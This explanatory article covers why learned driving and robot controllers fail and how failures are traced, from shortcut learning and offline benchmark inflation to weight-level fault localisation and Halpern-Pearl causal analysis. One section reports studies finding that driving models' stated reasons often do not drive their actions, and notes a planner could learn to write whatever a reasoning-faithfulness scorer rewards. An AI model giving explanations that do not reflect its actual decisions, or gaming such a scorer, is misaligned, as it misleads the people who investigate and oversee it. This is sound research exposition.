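The standard example is a car whose camera can see a brake light on its own dashboard. A driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and the light comes on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the hazard causes both the braking and the light. In the recordings, though, the light predicts very well whether the driver is braking a moment later, so a network trained on them can learn the rule "brake if the light is on".

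That rule can score very well. Suppose a recording has 10,000 images and the driver brakes ten times, for 30 images each. The rule is wrong at the start and end of each braking period, which makes 20 errors and an accuracy of 99.8%. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. The network would drive better if it couldn't see the dashboard, so de Haan and colleagues say that giving a network more information can make it perform worse. They propose finding out which inputs matter, either by letting the controller act and observing the results or by asking the expert.

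Robot arms make similar mistakes. Zhou and colleagues told an arm to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, then replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm reached for the empty spot. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". The bottle had always been in nearly the same place during training, so the network could succeed by learning to reach for that place without learning to recognize the bottle.

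Fei and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks without instructions as with them. When they asked models for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. A test that only reworded the instructions would have made these models seem to understand language well.

In self-driving research, the car's own motion is a common misleading cue. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) argues that a planner with direct access to its speed and acceleration can rely on them instead of the scene around it. Developers can randomly withhold past motion during training, a remedy that *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) traces to a system called ChauffeurNet. They can't withhold speed altogether, because a car needs it to judge its stopping distance. *Teaching VLMs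 What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open challenge.

### Good driving scores without seeing the traffic

Wrong cues can also inflate the scores developers use to compare systems. Many tests are offline, meaning they evaluate a planner against recorded driving. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) examines how much such a score depends on seeing the current traffic.

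Researchers took DrivoR, a planner that uses cameras, and replaced its view of the scene with data from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The planner could learn from this data where the road and crossings were, but not whether anyone was on them. The researchers ran it on NAVSIM, a widely used test in which a planner receives one moment from a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. In the test's first version, other road users repeat their recorded movements.

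| What the planner uses | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Nothing except its current speed and direction, which it keeps | 20.7 |
| Own motion and a navigation command, in a simple network | 66.4 |
| Own motion and a navigation command, in DrivoR | 72.9 |
| The same, plus memories of the place | 91.1 |
| The same, plus cameras but no memories | 93.7 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |

The planner without a view of the traffic came within 2.6 points of the one with cameras and beat several published camera-based systems. Löwens and colleagues found that the car's starting speed and acceleration often showed that the recorded driver was already braking, so the planner only had to keep braking, much like the network that follows the brake light. It also drove more cautiously, which avoids many collisions over four seconds.

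Replacing the cameras with memories caused a much larger drop in performance on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. Bench2Drive runs 220 routes in the CARLA simulator and gives the planner new sensor data after every planning step. An older planner, AD-MLP, had already shown the same pattern. It used only the car's own motion and navigation command, and it was competitive on nuScenes, an offline test, but failed on Bench2Drive.

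An offline score is therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts to traffic. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary camera-based planners ignore their camera input, or that offline tests rank them wrongly. The tests also differ in more than whether the loop is closed, since Bench2Drive has longer routes and more demanding situations. Making the other vehicles react may not fix an offline test, because the planner with memories still came close to the one with cameras in a newer version of NAVSIM where they do react.

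### Equal scores, different failures

Many different networks can fit the same training data and get the same test score, but behave differently in situations that the data and the test don't cover. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020.

In the brake-light example, a network that brakes for pedestrians and one that brakes when the light is on may both score above 99% on the recordings. Developers who choose between them by score could pick either.

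Results from Fei and colleagues illustrate the same point. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w scored 95.2% and 95.3% on the standard test. When objects were added or moved, OpenVLA-OFT_w succeeded more than twice as often as UniVLA, but UniVLA did better when the arm started in a different pose. So a developer who knows which model copes better with one change can't assume that it will cope better with another. Some difference is expected because the two models differ in design and training, but underspecification can also cause two copies of one design to behave differently if they started training from different random weights.

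Stress tests can tell such networks apart, but only for the changes that the testers thought to include.

### How a fix can break something else

When a conventional program mishandles one case, an engineer can often add a rule for that case alone. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so retraining it on one scene can change what it does in others. Suppose a car brakes too late for a child behind a parked van. Developers add similar scenes to the training data, and the car learns to brake earlier. But it may also learn to brake hard beside any parked van, which the driver behind may not expect.

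An average can hide such changes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares robot policies with and without a new training method on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With the camera moved, one policy succeeded on 31 tasks that its baseline had failed and failed on 28 that the baseline had solved, so the result changed on 59 tasks for a net gain of 3. In the same camera test, another policy gained 71 tasks and lost only 9, so large losses are not inevitable. Each policy tried each task only once, so some of the changes may be chance. A repair aimed at a single failure might also have a smaller effect than a new training method.

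Developers can guard against lost abilities by saving old scenes and testing every new version on them. This catches a new failure only if a saved scene triggers it. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), lists keeping earlier abilities while adapting to new conditions among the remaining challenges.

### Rare failures in a large fleet

If a car fails once in 100,000 trips, someone who takes ten trips a week would wait 192 years, on average, to experience a failure. A tester who takes 1,000 trips has a 99% chance of seeing none. But a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week will have about five failures a week.

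A failure therefore surprises a passenger who has had years of good trips, but the company expects failures every week, even though it can't tell which trips they will happen on. If the car becomes ten times as reliable while the fleet makes ten times as many trips, there will still be five failures a week.

Rarity also makes the remaining failures harder to fix. Developers tend to find the common types of failure first. Suppose 100 types remain, and each occurs once in 10 million trips. Together they still cause one failure in 100,000 trips. But at 500,000 trips a week, each type appears only once every 20 weeks, so developers would wait more than a year for three examples of it. Removing one type would prevent only 1% of the remaining failures.

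### Do more data and larger models solve the problem?

The evidence largely supports the view that failures keep getting rarer as developers collect more data and build better models. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, and robot policies have improved quickly on the tests that exposed their weaknesses.

In the 2025 LIBERO-Plus study, the best existing model succeeded on 69.6% of the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%. The improvement was largest when the arm started in a different pose, where the best result rose from 46.2% to 96.2% within a year. The difficulty with new starting poses in 2025 was therefore not a lasting limitation of these models.

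More data doesn't help equally with every weakness, though. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs with varied conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. ΔWAM later did much better on starting poses with a new training method, without the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its competitors had, so progress on that weakness doesn't seem to have depended on the amount of data alone.

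The newer model still fails more often when conditions change, on 12.2% of the altered tasks compared with 1.8% of the standard ones. *ΔWAM* says that new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved. These tests all took place in simulation and cover only changes that researchers have already listed.

Whether extra data helps also depends on what it contains. In ten times as many recordings from the car with the visible brake light, the light would still predict the driver's braking just as well. The training data must include examples in which the light and the hazard don't occur together, and developers can collect these on purpose only if they already suspect that the network relies on the light.

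## Why does access to a network's weights not explain its failures?

An engineer who has a network's weights can repeat every calculation that led to a crash. Those calculations might show, for example, that the network commanded a gentle left turn, but not what it misidentified as open road. Researchers have tried to explain networks' behavior by highlighting the pixels that affect an output, ranking the weights most closely associated with failures, and training models to generate explanations in words. These methods can expose some faults, but none yet reliably explains a crash.

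### Secret, unreadable and hard to trace

A company may keep its network secret because the network is valuable property. The network is then a black box to outsiders, even if its workings are simple. A court or regulator could remove this kind of opacity by ordering the company to hand over the weights.

Disclosing the weights would not make the computation understandable, though. Anyone can understand the two-unit steering network used earlier to illustrate proof by reading its weights, since each unit handles one side of the lane. Nobody can do this with the competition's cruise-control network, which has about 1,800 weights. A weight also has no meaning without the other weights. In the two-unit network, multiplying a unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves every command unchanged, so input weights of 0.05 and 0.5 can produce the same commands.

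In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) write mainly about military systems. They distinguish opacity in practice, when a network has too many connections for anyone to check, from opacity in principle, when no human could understand the system at all. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Opacity in principle is harder to establish, because one of their reasons is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, which could change. Their case for opacity in practice is stronger, because developers may retrain a network within weeks or months, before anyone could finish reviewing the old version.

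It is also hard to understand how training produced the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this "learning opacity". In the most common training methods, the program repeatedly adjusts each weight $w_i$ by a small step:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here *L* is the network's error on the current example and ε sets the size of the step. The derivative measures how the error would respond to a change in $w_i$, and it also depends on the current values of the other weights. An engineer who wants to know why one weight ended up at 0.5 therefore has to track how all the others changed during training.

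The result also depends on the training data and on how the program chooses the random starting weights. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, changing a single parameter of the distribution from which those weights were drawn determined whether the network learned its task at all. In another, a similar change altered the test error by up to 12%.

Developers have a complete description of the training process because they have the program, the data and the settings. They still usually can't predict what a change will do without training the network again. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would fundamentally change how networks learn. Developers can experiment, however. If a car brakes beside every parked van, they can retrain its network without certain recordings and see whether it still brakes. But each attempt requires another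 training run, and the weights don't show which recordings to leave out.

### Which pixels mattered?

A saliency map is a picture that shows how strongly each part of an input image affected the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, meaning how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a function of two inputs:

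$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. If $w_1$ is 5 and $w_2$ is 0.1, the map highlights the first input.

A good map could have exposed the network that learned to brake when its dashboard light was on. The light would have been bright on the map and the pedestrian dark, so the developers would have seen the problem before the car drove anywhere. But trusting a map because it highlights something sensible is dangerous, because a program that only traces outlines would also highlight a pedestrian, without using any information about the network.

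Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests. In the first, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer. A random network can't recognise pedestrians, so its map should look different. In the second, the tester trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can't have learned the real connection between images and labels, so its map should also differ. According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that were independent of what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back from the output to the pixels.

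Later work made the conclusions about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the tests. If a picture contains only one object, the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the tests on these images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same two tests to networks that locate objects in an image, which are closer to what a car uses.

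The 2021 paper accepts the tests' principle that a map unaffected by the network can't explain it. Failing a fair test is therefore a good reason to reject a method, but passing one is much weaker evidence in its favor, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

Even a correct saliency map shows which parts of an image the network was sensitive to, but not why. If a perception module misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the map may be blank around the pedestrian. The engineer already knew the module had missed the person, and still can't tell whether the coat, the posture or the rain caused the miss.

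### One output is not a crash

A saliency map explains a single output, but a crash usually follows from many. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, and an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead. The controller, which issues ten commands per second, holds the car's speed until the obstacle is 20 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can. The car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

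The crash became unavoidable when the car passed the 25-metre mark, more than a second and a half before impact. In its last commands the network braked hard, which was the best option left, so an engineer who examined the final image would be trying to explain a correct decision. The commands before the 25-metre mark are hard to fault individually, because the car could still have stopped after each of them.

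The engineer also cannot use the recording to determine what would have happened if one command had been corrected, because every later image would have been different. The engineer has to run the loop again with that command corrected.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *SpectAcle* that an engineer can check each of a photo classifier's answers against a label, but has no such labels for driving commands. The engineer can judge those commands only by whether the whole run meets the specification.

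### Ranking the suspicious weights

Programmers have long used a technique called spectrum-based fault localisation to find bugs in ordinary software. They run many tests and look for lines of code that the program executes often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. SpectAcle applies the idea to the weights of a neural controller. Lyu and colleagues assume that the controller's decisions are to blame for the failure, and not, for example, a sensor. The method then works as follows:

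1. Run a set of tests. For each failing run, keep the commands up to the moment when the system first violates its specification. For each passing run, keep them all.
2. At every command, calculate each weight's "forward impact". This is the weight's share of the input to its neuron (one unit of the network), multiplied by how sensitive the command is to that neuron.
3. In each layer, mark the weights with the highest impact as active. Count how often each weight was active in failing runs and in passing runs.
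4. Turn the counts into a suspiciousness score, and list the weights with the highest scores.

For step 2, suppose two weights contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron's input. Their shares are ¾ and −¼. If the command changes by 2 for each unit of change in the neuron, the weights' impacts are 1.5 and 0.5, ignoring the sign.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two weights and two runs. The passing run has four commands, and the failing run violates the specification at its third. The second weight is active at one command in the passing run and at all three in the failing run. The method scales the three up to four, so that the shorter run counts equally. One of the scoring formulas, called Jaccard, gives

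$$\frac{\text{active in failing runs}}{\text{all failing} + \text{active in passing runs}} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

The first weight is never active in the failing run and scores 0, so the method reports the second.

A variant of SpectAcle gives more weight to commands close to the violation, and it did better on 9 of 13 benchmarks. That weighting is reasonable if errors usually come late, but in the braking example it would put the most weight on the commands to brake hard, which were correct.

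A second method, Tactical, ranks whole neurons and looks at how their outputs change over time. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, tried eight definitions of an active neuron. One counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds a threshold at any moment, and another if it stays above the threshold for a set time. The definition that worked best overall requires a rise in output within 1.5 seconds. Tactical then counts the passing and failing runs in which each neuron was active, and scores the neurons much as SpectAcle scores weights.

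### How well does the ranking work?

To measure success, the researchers needed to know where the faults were, so they introduced the faults themselves. They started with networks of 18 to 675 weights that passed all 100 tests for a cruise control, an engine's fuel control, a steam condenser or a water tank. They changed a few weights to random values and kept the damaged networks that still passed between 10% and 90% of the tests.

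| | SpectAcle | Tactical |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | weights | neurons |
| Damaged controllers | 6,067 | 3,504 |
| Weights changed in each | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Average share of faults found, by benchmark | 15% to 61% | 10% to 30% |
| The same for a random choice | about 10% | about 10% |
| Controllers repaired to pass every test | 11 of 12 | 18 of 18 |

The shares of faults found are averages over shortlists of different lengths, up to a fifth of the network, using the setting or definition that did best overall. SpectAcle averages about 31% across its benchmarks and Tactical about 21%, so both do better than chance overall, though Tactical did not on one of its 12 benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues write that SpectAcle "can detect most of the faults", but its average was above half on only two of its 13 benchmarks, so the claim presumably relies on the longer shortlists.

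On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, 90% to 97% of the weights on SpectAcle's shortlists were unaltered. Much of this is unavoidable, because a shortlist of 90 weights from a network with one altered weight must contain at least 89 unaltered ones. Even with a perfect ranking, 73% to 91% of the listed weights on those benchmarks would have been unaltered.

The scoring formulas are rules of thumb. One called Tarantula was the best of those tested for Tactical and the worst for SpectAcle.

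The repair results look much better. The researchers gave the suspicious weights to a program that searches for new values, and it brought almost every controller up to 100% on the tests. But neither study reports how the repaired controllers did on new tests or includes a comparison with repairing randomly chosen weights. For SpectAcle, the researchers also picked shortlists that they knew contained every altered weight, which an engineer with a real fault couldn't do. A search that can adjust dozens of weights might be able to fix 100 tests without finding the fault.

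Six of Tactical's 18 repairs are more informative, because those controllers had failed some tests after ordinary training, without deliberate damage. They passed 53% to 89% of tests before repair and every test afterwards. Such a network may have no faulty neuron. The network that follows the brake light learned a pattern that was in its training data, and the mistake may be spread over thousands of weights.

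Both methods also need many failures. The simulated track car crashed in about one in 180 random layouts, so a set of 100 random tests would more likely than not contain no crashes. Engineers could use falsification to collect failing runs, but the ranking would describe what those runs have in common without explaining any one of them.

A repair program can use a weight's location to narrow its search, but an engineer learns very little from it. A programmer who finds a suspicious line of ordinary code can read it and may see that someone typed 10 instead of 100. Knowing that the 37th weight in the second layer is suspicious doesn't let an engineer read off what the car misjudged, or in which other situations it will do so again. Elimelech and colleagues explain a crash by the obstacles in the scene, without using the network's interior, as *How do algorithms find the cause of a failure,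 and how well do they work?* describes.

### Models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models produce an explanation in words, such as "slowing for the cyclist ahead", along with a planned path. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), early models of this kind described the scene or answered questions about it, and newer ones write out a chain of reasoning before they produce the path.

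*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models compute the text and the path separately from the same visual features. In such a model, the text can match the path every time without affecting it, because both depend on the same view of the cyclist. Agreement is therefore not evidence that the car slowed down for the stated reason, and an investigator cannot rely on the text to explain a crash.

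Researchers have to change a model's written reasons to find out whether they affect the path it plans. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) did this with two models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD. For the same scene, the researchers inserted contradictory reasons for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths stayed almost identical as long as the model had either its camera images or data on its own recent motion. Deleting the reasons also made little difference. The reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any test, and they slightly influenced OpenREAD only when the researchers removed the images.

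*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same model. On a benchmark called VLADriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its actions, while that of another model, ORION, did not. VLADriveBench runs the models in the CARLA simulator, where small effects on each action could build up over a run, whereas *CausalDriveBench* compared planned paths. This difference might explain some of the disagreement, but that is a guess. The evidence doesn't settle whether Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its stated reasons, and it gives no basis for assuming that an untested model does.

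A model that ignores an absurd instruction may also be behaving sensibly. If someone inserts "accelerate hard" while the camera shows a red light, the model should disregard the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* adds a test that avoids this problem. The researchers edit the image to remove the object that the model gave as its reason, then have the model produce new reasons and a new path. If the model said it was slowing for a cyclist and still slows in the same way without the cyclist, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

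Developers are also trying to make a model's stated reasons affect its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a planner on about 100,000 driving scenes with one reward for accurate paths and another for faithful reasoning, which a separate model scores. The planner could learn to write whatever the scoring model scores highly. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a method by Wu and colleagues for robot arms. The robot generates several possible movements and simulates the outcome of each, and a second model picks the one that best matches the written plan. The plan therefore influences the action, but the choice is limited to the movements the robot generated.

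*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that writing long explanations is too slow for real-time driving. Developers can train a model with written reasons and then have it drive without producing them. The model may drive better as a result, but an investigator would have no text to read.

Even unfaithful reasons can be useful as a warning. If a model writes "stopping for the pedestrian" but plans a path that doesn't stop, at least one of the two is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* studies how to detect such mismatches while the car is driving. Such a monitor can't detect the error if the model misses the pedestrian in both its text and its path.

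### Do readable modules remove the opacity?

Modular designs make many failures easier to explain, because engineers can read the list of objects that perception passes to the planner. They can use this list to narrow down where a fault occurred without interpreting any weights. If the car hits a cyclist who is missing from the list, the fault is in perception. If the list includes the cyclist with the right position and speed, the fault is in a later stage.

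The list also gives engineers something to test. Lyu and colleagues exclude perception networks from Tactical because engineers can already test and debug them in isolation by comparing each output with the right answer. A controller's commands have no right answers to compare them with, so Lyu and colleagues have to test the controller as part of the whole system.

This reply is strongest when the planner receives only the list, because the list must then affect what the car does. The tests of written reasons could not establish that the reasons had such an effect. Many end-to-end systems also produce a list of objects, but as a side output, and their planners use the network's internal features instead. The cyclist could then be on the list without influencing the path. Engineers can check by deleting the cyclist from the planner's actual input and running the planner again.

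A readable interface helps engineers locate a failure, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the module. An engineer who knows that perception missed the cyclist still doesn't know why, or which other cyclists it will miss. For many purposes, knowing which module failed is enough. A company can collect more images of similar cyclists, and an investigator can report that the car failed to detect one. *What have investigations of self-driving crashes been able to explain?* discusses how much such logs have helped in practice.

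The cause of a crash is harder to identify from logs when two modules each perform slightly badly. Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a cyclist has stopped 25 metres ahead. Perception detects the cyclist half a second late, by which time the car has travelled 7.5 metres. The planner then brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead of the 8 that the car can manage, so the car needs another 22.5 metres to stop, and it hits the cyclist. Fixing either fault would have prevented the crash, because prompt detection would have left enough room for the gentle braking, and hard braking would have stopped the car within the 17.5 metres that remained after the late detection. The log records both faults exactly, but an engineer still needs a rule for deciding which one caused the crash.

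## What makes something the cause of a failure?

If A and B both happened, the simplest way to tell whether A caused B is to ask whether B would have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. The test works for the car that hit a cyclist 25 metres ahead because it detected the cyclist late and then braked too gently. Fixing either fault would have prevented the crash, so both were causes.

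Now suppose that the cyclist had stopped 20 metres ahead. Fixing either fault alone would not have prevented the crash. With prompt detection but gentle braking, the car would have needed 22.5 metres to stop. With late detection but hard braking, it would have needed 21.5 metres, 7.5 before braking and 14 while braking. Only fixing both faults would have prevented the crash. By the but-for test, neither fault caused it, even though the car was further from stopping in time than before.

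### Arsonists and stone-throwers

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each would have been enough on its own. In the standard example, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Each arsonist can truthfully claim that the forest would have burned without their match.

Preemption is a harder case, because only one of the two possible causes did the damage. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically in 2000.

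Both cases are about actual causation, meaning what brought about one particular event. General causation is about what tends to happen, as in "rain causes accidents". Researchers usually study it with statistics from many events, to predict new ones. A thousand simulated runs might show that obstacles near a bend make crashes more likely, but a particular crash near a bend may have had nothing to do with the bend.

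### Structural equations

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, handle these cases by writing down how each event depends on the others. For the bottle, each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Suzy hits} = \text{Suzy throws}$$
$$\text{Billy hits} = \text{Billy throws} \wedge \neg\,\text{Suzy hits}$$
$$\text{bottle shatters} = \text{Suzy hits} \vee \text{Billy hits}$$

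These are structural equations. Each one describes a separate mechanism, and the variable on the left depends on those on the right but not the reverse. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value, such as "Suzy throws = 0", and leaves the others unchanged. Background facts that the investigator takes for granted, such as the children's reasons for throwing, form the context and cannot be causes in the model.

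Researchers have proposed several definitions of an actual cause in terms of these equations. The simplest is the one that Halpern (2015) gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of variables *X*, with the values *x* that they actually had, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened.
2. There are other values *x*′, and a set of other variables *W*, such that changing *X* to *x*′ while holding *W* at its actual values prevents the outcome.
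3. No smaller part of *X* meets these conditions.

If *W* is empty and *X* is a single variable, this is the but-for test. Holding other variables fixed solves the bottle problem. Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle, so we hold "Billy hits" at 0. If we then stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still shatters if we stop him from throwing, whatever else we hold fixed.

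For the two matches, the outcome changes only if both matches change, whatever the choice of *W*. The cause is therefore the pair, and each match is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition counted each match as a cause by itself, because it also let the investigator imagine that the other match had not been lit.

One objection is that holding "Billy hits" at 0 means imagining a strange world, in which a perfect thrower throws and misses. Chockler and Halpern accept in *Responsibility and Blame* that an investigator might want to rule out such settings. Halpern replies that 0 is the value "Billy hits" actually had, and that people give the same reason when they single out Suzy, since they say that her stone hit the bottle and his did not.

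A more serious objection is that the verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes. Without the two "hits" variables, Suzy and Billy play identical roles in the equations. Halpern describes a fire in which lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start it. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of the cause. If the investigator adds a variable for "match without lightning", the lightning alone is the cause.

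Halpern and Pearl regard the dependence of causal verdicts on the chosen model as a strength, because it lets people argue about which model describes the world better. Similarly, a prosecutor trying to show in court that one gunman and not another killed someone needs evidence that would have been different if the other had done it, such as the side on which the bullet entered. Still, anyone reading a causal verdict about a crash should first check which variables the model includes.

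### Sufficient explanations and responsibility

Elimelech and colleagues apply this theory to crashes by adapting definitions from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024). For images, each variable records whether a pixel keeps its original colour or turns black, while for crashes, each variable records whether an obstacle stays on the track or is removed. A final variable is 1 if the new run has the same outcome as the original and 0 otherwise.

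A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the outcome on an otherwise empty track, but fails to reproduce it whenever one or more of them are removed.

By contrast, a set is necessary if removing all of it from the original scene changes the outcome but removing only part of it does not. In a model this simple, a necessary set is the same as an actual cause under Halpern's definition.

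An obstacle's responsibility is a score based on the smallest necessary set that contains it:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{\text{number of obstacles in that set}}$$

If no necessary set contains the obstacle, its responsibility is 0. Chockler and Halpern introduced the score using elections as an example. If a candidate wins 6–5, changing any one of the six winning votes changes the result, so each of those six voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, six votes have to change, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In both examples, the scores add up to more than 1, so they don't have to sum to 1 as shares would.

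Responsibility has no moral meaning here, since the score does not depend on anyone's intentions or knowledge. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, blame, that depends on knowledge. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. The responsibility score matches people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which the score was a better predictor than a simple but-for test of how people divided responsibility within a group.

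### A crash with three obstacles

Suppose a car swerves round obstacle A and hits obstacle B. Obstacle C stands beyond B, on the same path. An investigator runs the simulation with every combination of obstacles:

| Obstacles on the track | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (the original scene) | hits B |
| A and B | hits B |
| A and C | hits C |
| B and C | no crash |
| Any one of them, or none | no crash |

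If the outcome is "hit B", the only sufficient explanation is A and B together. Removing A prevents the outcome because the car no longer swerves. Removing B also prevents it because the car hits C instead. A and B therefore each have responsibility 1. C belongs to no necessary set, so its responsibility is 0.

If the outcome is defined only as "crashed", A and C together also produce it, so they are a second sufficient explanation. Removing B alone no longer changes the outcome, and neither does removing C alone, but removing both does, so B and C form a necessary set of two.

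| | Outcome: "hit B" | Outcome: "crashed" |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanations | A and B | A and B; A and C |
| Responsibility of A | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility of B | 1 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility of C | 0 | 1/2 |

With the coarser outcome, C gets the same score as B, although the car never reached C. This is the same problem as in the Suzy and Billy example, with C in the role of Billy's stone.

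### Who chooses the failure types?

This is why Elimelech and colleagues compare failure types, so that the outcome is the same only if the car hits the same obstacle.

Halpern and Pearl considered a similar solution for the bottle, with one outcome for "shattered by Suzy's stone" and another for "shattered by Billy's". They thought it "borders on cheating", because whoever records the outcome must already know the cause. This objection is weaker for the car, because a simulator can record which obstacle the car touched without anyone needing a theory of causation.

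However, defining outcomes more finely changes what responsibility means. B has responsibility 1 for "hit B", but the car would still have crashed without B, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that removing B would make the car safe.

Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar puzzle about a forest. Heavy rain in April keeps the forest too wet to burn during the storms in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The rain was a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but it wasn't a cause of there being a fire at all. In the same way, an obstacle that only diverts a car from one collision into another is a cause of the collision that happened, but not of the car crashing at all.

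So neither column of the table is wrong, and the user must choose between them. When money is at stake, people may favor different choices. A contractor who left C on the road would prefer "hit B", which gives C a score of 0, while the owner of B would prefer "crashed", which halves B's score. Investigators can limit the influence of these preferences by choosing the failure types before they run any simulations, or by reporting the results for both.

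The boundaries between types also have to be chosen carefully. A follow-up paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), counts a crash "on or close to" an obstacle as belonging to that obstacle, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. Very narrow types aren't useful either, because if the outcome were the car's exact path, the explanation would have to include every obstacle that had nudged the car even slightly.

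### The track as background

An investigator can't remove the track's width the way they can remove an obstacle, and the simulator places the obstacles relative to the track. Elimelech and colleagues therefore keep the track's curve, range and width at their original values and look for causes only among the obstacles. Every explanation is implicitly conditional on that track.

Halpern and Pearl treat oxygen in a forest fire the same way. If the investigator takes oxygen for granted, it can't be a cause, though someone studying fires on Mount Everest would include it among the possible causes.

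Elimelech and colleagues argue that holding the track fixed would be the right choice anyway, because changing a parameter can be seen as changing the type of failure. This argument is less convincing. If a slightly wider track would have let the car pass between A and B, most people would call the narrowness a cause, and a road designer would want to know about it. The width can't be removed, but that is a problem only for the definition of a sufficient explanation, which begins with everything removed. Halpern's definition of an actual cause needs only an alternative value, such as 1.8 units instead of 1.6.

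### Obstacles that the car never saw

An obstacle can affect the car only through the car's sensors, unless the car hits it. Elimelech and colleagues therefore include only obstacles that the car observed in their explanations, and rely on the simulator to report which ones it observed.

The restriction to observed obstacles matters even with failure types. Suppose a further obstacle, D, stands directly behind A, where the lidar cannot detect it. The car swerves round A and hits B, as before. If the investigator removes A, the lidar detects D, and the car swerves round D and hits B. "D and B" therefore reproduces the crash into B, although the car had no information about D in the original run. The restriction excludes this explanation.

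The investigator still has to decide whether D stays on the track while testing the other obstacles. The definition starts from an empty track, so D is absent, B alone causes no crash, and the explanation is A and B. If D stays, B alone appears to be enough, and A drops out of the explanation even though the car swerved round A. Elimelech and colleagues note that unobserved obstacles can also have the opposite effect and stop a set from qualifying as an explanation. This can happen if they stay on the track, because the car may take a new path and hit one of them.

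### Can two layers represent events in time?

The causal model for a crash has only two layers, one for the obstacles and one for the outcome. It omits what happened in between, such as when the car began to turn.

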